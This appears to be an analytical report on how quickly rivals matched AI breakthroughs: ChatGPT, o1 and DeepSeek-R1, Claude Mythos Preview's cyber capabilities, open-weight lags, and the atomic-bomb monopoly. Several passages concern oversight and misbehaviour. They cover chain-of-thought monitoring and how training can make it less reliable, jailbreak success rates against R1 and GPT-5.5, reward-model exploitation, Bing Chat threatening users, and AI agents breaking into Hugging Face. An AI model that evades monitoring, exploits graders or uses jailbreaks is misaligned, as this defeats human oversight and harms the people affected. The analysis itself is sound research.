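| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA, Meta | Researchers on request |
| 13 March 2023 | Alpaca, Stanford University | Anyone, through an online demonstration |
| 14 March 2023 | Claude, Anthropic | Businesses and developers on request |
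| 16 March 2023 | Ernie Bot, Baidu | Invited users |
| 21 March 2023 | Bard, Google | People from a waiting list in the US and UK |

Bing Chat doesn't show how fast a rival could follow, because it ran on an early version of GPT-4 and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. The first actual rivals, Claude, Ernie Bot and Bard, came out within a week of one another, between 15 and 16 weeks after ChatGPT. That was too little time to train a model of this size from nothing, test it and build a product around it, but their developers already had language models. Baidu had published a GPT-3-like model in 2021, Google had LaMDA, and Anthropic had an early Claude.

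The method for turning a text predictor into an assistant was also public. In early 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both described how to do it with reinforcement learning from people's ratings. ChatGPT gave rivals little new technical information, but it showed them that an enormous number of people wanted to talk to such a model, even one that often made things up. Fortune compared it to the iPod, which started the boom in portable music players though it was far from the first.

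Some of the releases went badly. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In long conversations, Bing Chat threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited it to five questions per conversation. A few more weeks of testing would probably have revealed this behaviour. In *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the competition "a race to the bottom" because companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

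Ernie Bot was slower to reach the general public. China introduced rules for such services in the summer of 2023, and Baidu opened the chatbot to everyone only on 31 August, after the government approved it. A regulator can therefore delay a release that a company has already decided on.

### Cheap copies

Meta trained its LLaMA models, which had between 7 and 65 billion weights, for longer than was usual for their size. It reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. That version could run on a single graphics card, whereas GPT-3's weights fill about 350 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of four of the largest AI chips of 2022. Meta meant to give LLaMA only to approved researchers, but about a week after the announcement someone posted the weights online for anyone to download.

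LLaMA could only continue a text. The Stanford team turned the smallest version of LLaMA into an assistant, Alpaca, by training it on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. The extra training took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the students who built Alpaca preferred its answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times, but the test was small and the tasks were easy. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that models trained this way imitated ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge.

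Stanford took its demonstration down after about a week because of the cost and the false answers. But it had already published the training examples and code, and other groups built on them within days. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially. Its chat version came reasonably close to the original ChatGPT.

### The five dates

| Date | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
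|---|---|---|
| Internal result | Perhaps October 2019 | By 30 November 2022 |
| Disclosure | 28 May 2020 | 30 November 2022 |
| First match | December 2020, Gopher | Possibly before disclosure, Claude |
| First rival deployment | By August 2021, Jurassic-1 | 14 March 2023, Claude |
| Wide availability | March 2023, leaked LLaMA | July 2023, Llama 2 |

OpenAI's GPT-3 was about 22 months ahead of Jurassic-1, a model of the same size that the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened to outside developers. This figure relies on Cottier's low-confidence guess that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before it published the paper. Counting from the paper gives a little over fourteen months. The date when such a model became widely available is debatable. Anyone could download BLOOM from July 2022, and Cottier estimates that running it on rented machines cost about $240 a day, but he later judged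 it very likely to be significantly worse than GPT-3.

OpenAI's lead with ChatGPT, measured from disclosure, was three and a half months, close to its lead with DALL-E 2. The lead would be longer if measured from early 2022, when OpenAI finished the underlying model, but Anthropic had Claude at almost the same time.

### A lead in technology and a lead in willingness

OpenAI led with GPT-3 because its rivals had not yet built such a model, but it led with ChatGPT largely because they had not yet decided to release one. Rivals need chips, people and time to catch up technically, but if they have only been holding back a release, the lead can end as soon as their managers change their minds.

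It is hard to tell from outside which kind of lead a company has. For most of 2021, outsiders comparing published English-language models would have put OpenAI well ahead of DeepMind, which had an undisclosed model that was better than GPT-3. A safety-minded inventor could make the same mistake and plan for a year of testing when a competitor already has a similar unreleased system. Releasing the invention might then prompt the competitor to release its own within weeks, even if the launch is low-key. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and when it released GPT-4 it acknowledged that quiet announcements do little to slow a race if the product is new and easy to use.

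### What holding back achieved

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that the company had held Claude back because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. NDTV reports that he thinks "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic lost the lead in the consumer market because of the decision. His estimate is plausible, since the rush that began in December 2022 would probably have started that summer if Anthropic had released Claude then.

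But Claude's existence also seems to have hurried OpenAI. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one participant suspected, with only 30% confidence, that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that this was a large part of why OpenAI developed ChatGPT. The Reuters account makes this look more likely, at least as an explanation of the timing. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until March 2023, rumours of Claude brought the release forward by almost four months. Holding Claude back probably gained time compared with releasing it, but building it at all may have lost time. Nobody can say which effect was larger, since March was only a date that OpenAI had considered.

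Anthropic used those months for safety research. In December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles, and it later used the method to train Claude. Its *Core views* says that the company began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The race had already started by then, so the release could not have set it off, but it did add a competitor.

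Google held back for longer, about eighteen months from LaMDA's announcement to ChatGPT's release. If it had released LaMDA to the public in 2021, the race might have started that much earlier. Google has less to show for the delay than Anthropic does. It had published LaMDA's method and lost two of the model's main developers, and when it rushed out Bard, the chatbot still got facts wrong in its own advertisement.

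In March 2023 Altman worried that others would build similar systems without some of OpenAI's safety limits, and he said society had only a limited time to react, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other AI developers working on ChatGPT-like* (2023). OpenAI had by then done much to shorten that time itself. Google and Anthropic could decide when to release their own chatbots but could not stop OpenAI from releasing one first.

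OpenAI's restraint with GPT-3 had been more effective. It never released the weights, and at first it gave outside developers access only after checking what they wanted to build. For about two years, hardly anyone could get around those checks by running a similar model themselves. The companies that could afford to train one also kept their weights private, and EleutherAI, which wanted to give one away, couldn't get enough chips.

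## Reasoning models, from o1 to DeepSeek-R1 and after

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI presented the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024, and kept its training method and most of its reasoning secret. Ten weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek let the public use a model that beat the version of o1 then available at competition mathematics. In January 2025 DeepSeek gave away a stronger model, R1, and explained how it had built R1. This is the closest recent case to an inventor trying to keep part of a new paradigm secret.

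### Rewarding right answers

Asking a language model to think step by step helps it solve more problems, a technique Willison traces to a May 2022 paper. But ordinary models learn to do this from people's written solutions, which usually leave out the checks and false starts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead. In the version of the method that is now public, the model attempts a problem with a known answer, a computer checks the result, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. Mathematics and programming have many such problems.

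OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more computation spent on each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a US contest for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems at the first attempt. o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day, solved 44.6%. The full o1, released in December, solved 74.4%.

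### What OpenAI withheld

The announcement included test scores, the two trends and a few samples of o1-preview's reasoning. It left out the model's size, the problems used in training, the scoring rules and the weights. In a talk that OpenAI posted in October, three contributors described only in general terms how o1 had learned to break problems into steps and correct its errors.

Users saw a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason, presumably because rivals could have trained their own models on the raw text. Another reason was safety. OpenAI hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating the user. This works only if the model has no incentive to disguise its reasoning, so OpenAI said it could not train the reasoning to follow company policy or please users, and it didn't want to show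 users reasoning that hadn't been trained this way.

### DeepSeek's method

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a text predictor with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. They first built a model called R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. The model receives a question, with an instruction to reason first and answer afterwards, and writes 16 separate attempts.
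2. A program scores each attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs computer code on test cases. It also gives a reward for marking clearly where the working ends and the answer begins.
3. The program compares each attempt's score with the scores of the other 15.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

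The comparison in the third step is the *advantage* of attempt $i$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If 12 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of only about 0.6. A rare success on a hard question therefore changes the weights more than a routine success on an easy one. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, so the base model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally.

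This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The usual alternative trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Researchers still use and modify GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares it with two later variants.

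R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Nobody had shown it how to check its work, but late in training it began to write "wait" much more often and go back over earlier steps. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To build R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning, with a small reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 solutions that passed a correctness check. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, trained the base model on the combined set, and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

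Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 took another 80 hours. DeepSeek puts the cost at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure leaves out the base model and the earlier experiments, so a newcomer would have paid much more.

### Six months of followers

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, DeepSeek | Anyone, on DeepSeek's website |
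| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's Qwen team | Anyone, by download |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Google | Anyone, on Google's site for developers |
| 20 January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | Anyone, by download or on DeepSeek's website |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI | Users of Moonshot's chatbot, in stages |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3, xAI | Paying subscribers |
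| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | Paying users, for its reasoning mode |

The first models to follow o1-preview matched it in mathematics but not in every area. DeepSeek reported that R1-Lite-Preview solved 52.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, more than o1-preview. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 50.0%. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek measured QwQ at 54.5%, while OpenAI reported 73.3% for o1-preview.

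By one way of measuring the lag, R1 was 4.3 months behind o1-preview. This method divides a test into steps, for example of five percentage points, and counts the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each step. Where those models were o1-preview and R1, the result is the 130 days between their releases. This overstates the lag in contest mathematics, because QwQ, an open-weight model, passed o1-preview's score in November. The figure is slightly too short for graduate science, where R1's score of 71.5% was still just below o1-preview's.

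### o1 and R1 on the same tests

| Test | o1, December 2024 version | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider, code editing | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
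| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Guo and colleagues had trouble accessing o1 from China, so they copied its scores from OpenAI's reports. Small differences in the table may therefore come from how each company ran the tests.

The AIME figures may also be inflated, because the 2024 problems were public before DeepSeek finished collecting its training text. DeepSeek filtered out copied passages but admits that it could have missed paraphrases. The 2025 contest is a fairer test because it was held after R1's release. R1 averaged 11.3 of 15 problems on it and o1 averaged 12.0, so R1's mathematical ability was clearly real.

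R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and contest programming, but worse at recalling facts and editing code. It had not caught up with OpenAI's best model, o3. OpenAI had announced o3 in December and said it solved 96.7% of the problems on the 2024 AIME.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, speculatively, o1's at 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the later training needed comparatively little compute. Most of R1's total also comes from its base model, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train (six operations per active weight per token, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens). The tenfold difference therefore mainly reflects a guess about the compute used for the two base models, and is little guide to how much compute it took to add reasoning.

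### When OpenAI had it working

In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a powerful discovery. Some staff thought a project called Q* could be a breakthrough because its model could solve certain mathematical problems at primary-school level. Reuters could not verify this. In July 2024 it reported that the project, now called Strawberry, aimed to improve reasoning. Two months later OpenAI released o1-preview.

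GPT-4 could already solve most primary-school problems in 2023, so if the report was accurate, the excitement was probably about a promising method. OpenAI may have needed most of the following ten months to turn that method into something like o1. The internal result could date from any point in that period.

The table below counts a match when a rival reached the same score in contest mathematics.

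| Date | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal result | Between November 2023 and September 2024 | By 12 September 2024 |
| Disclosure | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| First match | 20 November 2024, R1-Lite-Preview | 20 January 2025, R1 |
| First rival deployment | 20 November 2024, R1-Lite-Preview | 20 January 2025, R1 |
| Wide availability | 28 November 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview | 20 January 2025, R1 and its smaller copies |

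OpenAI's lead with o1-preview was at least ten weeks, or about a year counting from the first reports of Q*. The longer figure is close to the fourteen months for AlexNet and the transformer, but the method in those reports may not yet have produced anything comparable to o1. Either way, OpenAI probably gained more time by saying nothing before September than by hiding the details afterwards.

### Why ten weeks was enough

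DeepSeek found that a simple method, rewarding only the final result, worked better than two more complicated ones it had tried. It first trained a network to grade each step of the working, an approach that OpenAI researchers had published in 2023, but steps were hard to define and the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. It also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game. DeepSeek may have lost some time on these two approaches because OpenAI did not disclose its own method.

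Other companies were already working on similar ideas. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that Anthropic was already having its models write hidden reasoning in a more limited way.

DeepSeek may have had a small reasoning model before o1 came out in September 2024. Guo and colleagues describe training Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, by reinforcement learning until it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME. Alibaba's own finished version solved 7.9%. Their wording could mean that they ran this experiment before o1 came out, or only that the Alibaba model was older than o1. If they ran it before o1 came out, DeepSeek discovered the main effect independently.

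Strong base models probably saved the most time. DeepSeek's early trials failed with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters but succeeded with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion. When it applied the method to Alibaba's freely available 32-billion-parameter base model, the resulting model solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME, slightly more than o1-preview. Epoch AI suggests that copying a closed model's innovations might require a new training run of about three months, but R1-Zero, which started from an existing base model, needed just over eight days.

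The announcement of o1-preview probably set the timing of other companies' releases. Epoch AI compares such moments to the first four-minute mile, which showed other runners that it was possible. Six other companies released reasoning models within six months of o1-preview, which is unlikely to be a coincidence even if several had started earlier.

An inventor who finds a new way to train the kind of model rivals already have could therefore realistically have a lead of only ten weeks. The lead would probably be longer for a new architecture, because rivals would first have to train a base model of the new kind.

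### A safety practice that rivals didn't copy

OpenAI did not train o1's chain of thought for good behaviour, so that people could monitor it. DeepSeek reproduced o1's ability but did not adopt this precaution. Its last round of training scored the whole response for harmlessness, including the chain of thought. This may make the chain of thought less offensive, but by OpenAI's reasoning it also makes it a less reliable warning sign.

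DeepSeek's main protection was a filter outside the model. In DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 sensitive questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it. The rate for o1, with whatever filters OpenAI used, was 9.0%. When the testers added *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. DeepSeek advised others who offered R1 as a service to install similar protection, but people who downloaded the weights could run the model without any.

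## Claude Mythos Preview and the use of a short lead for cyber defence, 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own programs. In 2022 Anthropic had held back its first chatbot to avoid starting a race. By 2026 the race was well under way, and Anthropic hoped to use a short lead to protect others. OpenAI released a roughly comparable model 16 days later. In October the best open-weight model was still months behind.

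### What the model could do

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider misuse it, for example to read private files. An *exploit* is a working method for doing this. A *patch* corrects the mistake, but protects only people who have installed it. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, so a model that finds them can help either side.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on short exercises and on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take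 a person about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

Mythos Preview seems to have been a bigger advance in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into one index. The model was about 7 months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

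The evidence on how well Mythos Preview finds flaws is mixed. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl's developers had already checked the code with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted programme Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). About 50 organisations took part at first, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models.

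Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company restricted the model because no company, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Anthropic expected similar models to exist elsewhere soon and wanted the makers of the most important software to repair their code first.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

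On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release. A week later, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Either the safeguards were nearly ready on 2 June or Anthropic accepted weaker ones than it had wanted. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that a US government directive at one point forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide.

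### How soon OpenAI caught up

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an AISI comparison in which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look about equal. But Epoch AI points out that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. AISI tested a newer version in May, and Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) quotes the results.

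| Model | Expert exercises | Full attacks on the company network | Full attacks on a simulated industrial plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI had earlier given the first model 73% on expert exercises, so a difference of three points between models probably means little.

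On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, compared with 7 months for the version of Mythos Preview that the partners had. OpenAI had caught up with that version by July at the latest. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the company network than Claude Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor that Anthropic had released in June. Counting from disclosure, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore 16 days by the looser standard and at most about three and a half months by the stricter one. On 2 June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, which may still prove right for most of them, although OpenAI, its closest rival, took less time.

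OpenAI started its own programme for trusted defenders on 7 May, and it also put safeguards on GPT-5.5. But AISI's testers found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

### How far behind open-weight models were

No company can monitor or block people who run a model from downloaded weights, so the release of a comparable open-weight model is a more important deadline for defenders than the release of GPT-5.5 was.

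AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured the lag by matching each open model with a closed model that had performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short exercises, which ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models on its simulated networks.

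In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months by comparing the index score of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the best closed models' earlier scores.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short exercises | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short exercises | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
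| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None, below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | The best of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarised the lag it found as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's index includes several tests of building exploits and of long attacks, where AISI also found a larger lag, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap widened again after July. The index also includes AISI's own exercises and networks, so the two measurements aren't fully independent. AISI trusts its network results less because it has only a few networks, and it thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up for them. CAISI, its American counterpart, also judged GLM-5.2's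 cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

The lag seems shorter for finding and investigating flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good at this as the leading American models. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of two of those models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

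These lags don't show when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview, because the closed models in the comparison all came out before it. Adding 6 or 7 months to April gives October or November 2026, but Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend. If open models keep improving at the rate closed ones did before April, they would take 13 or 14 months to match it, which means around the middle of 2027. This estimate is rough, and distillation or a sudden advance could make it happen sooner. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump of April 2026.

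According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's cyber abilities, and let selected security partners use it in the meantime. Z.ai may have been following Anthropic's example. Two weeks is very little time, though, since Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average.

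### The five dates

| Date | Mythos Preview | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Internal result | Before 7 April 2026 | Anthropic had already used it to find flaws |
| Disclosure | 7 April 2026 | Anthropic's announcement |
| First match | 23 April 2026, or by July for the stronger version | GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol |
| First rival deployment | 23 April 2026, or by July | The same two models |
| Wide availability | Not by mid-October 2026 | Epoch AI's index |

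The leading laboratories' own models caused harm before open models had caught up. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by combining at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, as Epoch AI notes. Anthropic then reported that its own models had compromised outside companies' systems during tests, though without finding or exploiting any complex flaws. Restricting customers' access does not prevent accidents of this kind.

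### More flaws made public

Software makers and researchers publish vulnerabilities in a shared register called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 entries of high or critical severity in June from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly number before Mythos Preview. A later count raised both June's number, to 1,550, and the pre-Mythos record, so the ratio fell to a little over three. July had about 2,500 entries, or five times the pre-Mythos record.

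Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the figures for everyone who reports to the register, and these kept rising into the autumn.

| Month | High and critical entries, 2025 | High and critical entries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1,770 | 2,561 |
| June | 1,359 | 4,125 |
| August | 1,499 | 7,045 |
| October | 1,718 | 8,491 |

Mythos Preview can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI's models were doing similar work from the spring, and companies were spending much more on looking for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of these flaws with the same money. The counts also use publication dates, so they include flaws found months earlier.

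### Few of them fixed

A week after the launch, Fortune (2026) quoted Shane Fry of RunSafe Security as saying that "vulnerability discovery is outpacing patching." The figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, suggest that he was right. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded Anthropic's totals for May, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviewed its records almost five months after the launch.

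| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | Almost five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Patched | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last figure is uncertain because Anthropic's detailed list and its summary page do not match. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he took both numbers from Anthropic.

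Human work limited how fast flaws could be fixed. By 22 May Anthropic had passed on 1,129 flaws unchecked, because the maintainers had asked it to report them directly. Security firms or Anthropic's staff confirmed the others before reporting them. In both cases maintainers had to write and test a correction, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May Anthropic could fairly say it was still early, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By about the time of Garrity's count, those 90 days had passed for everything reported by 22 May, and even the higher number of patches equalled only about a quarter of those reports.

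Some of the unpatched flaws are less serious than Anthropic first thought. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Companies repaired their own code faster than volunteers did. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that uses a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

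A patch can also help attackers by revealing where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders therefore have to deliver patches quickly as well as write them, even against models weaker than Mythos Preview.

### Who got access, and who could check

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic replies that details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret, but Anthropic could still have published how many each partner had found and fixed. Without those numbers, outsiders can check the programme's results mainly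 for open-source software, where patching was slow, and can't tell how much safer the partners' products became.

Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, which makes sense because a repair by Microsoft or Apple can protect all its customers. But by June only about 200 organisations had been offered access, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. Those left out had to rely on public models and other people's patches. Fry was particularly worried about places such as factories, where organisations struggle to keep up with new flaws even when someone else finds them.

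## How long secret or exclusive technologies lasted before AI

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. That is more than twice as long as OpenAI's lead with GPT-3. AI companies have mostly published their methods or sold access to their models, so openness alone could explain their short leads. The inventors of the atomic bomb, wartime radar and modern encryption had government support and secrecy laws to protect their work, but others still caught up within a few years. The atomic lead also depended heavily on materials and factories that software doesn't need.

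### The atomic monopoly

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction. It needs either a form of uranium that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal, or plutonium, which reactors make from the more common form. Producing either material took a huge effort. The Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) notes in *Superintelligence*.

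The Manhattan Project exploded its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. American officials had tried hard to predict this date because their plans for armies and treaties depended on it. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects their forecasts.

| Forecaster | Date | Time until a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
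| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace |
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the work was secret |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
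| CIA | September 1948 | Until mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

Only Vandenberg's forecast was too short, and he soon changed it to five years at most. President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build an atomic bomb, according to War on the Rocks, a magazine on military affairs.

Groves knew more about the bomb than anyone else in the table but made the longest forecasts. He thought Soviet scientists could work out the physics in about three years but doubted that a country ruined by war could build the plants. He was also confident because an organisation he ran secretly controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

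Groves was right about the obstacles. Gordin writes that the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet industry slowed the Soviet bomb project most. But uranium had seemed rare mainly because few people had needed it, and governments found plenty once they searched. Stalin also took factories from Central and Eastern Europe and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. Groves had assumed that a peacetime government would not go that far.

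The Soviet Union also had spies in the Manhattan Project, and its first bomb was roughly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Groves knew about some of the spying but seems not to have allowed for it. The historian David Holloway estimates that the spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If so, it would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, about when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected one. The spying may have saved less time than that, because a finished design was of little use until the country had enough uranium.

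Some forecasters said in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was five years away, and were still saying so in 1949. Forecasters seldom said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. The difference matters because the Soviet Union did not test its second bomb until September 1951 and first dropped one from an aircraft a month later. The American lead in usable weapons may therefore have lasted up to two years longer than the monopoly.

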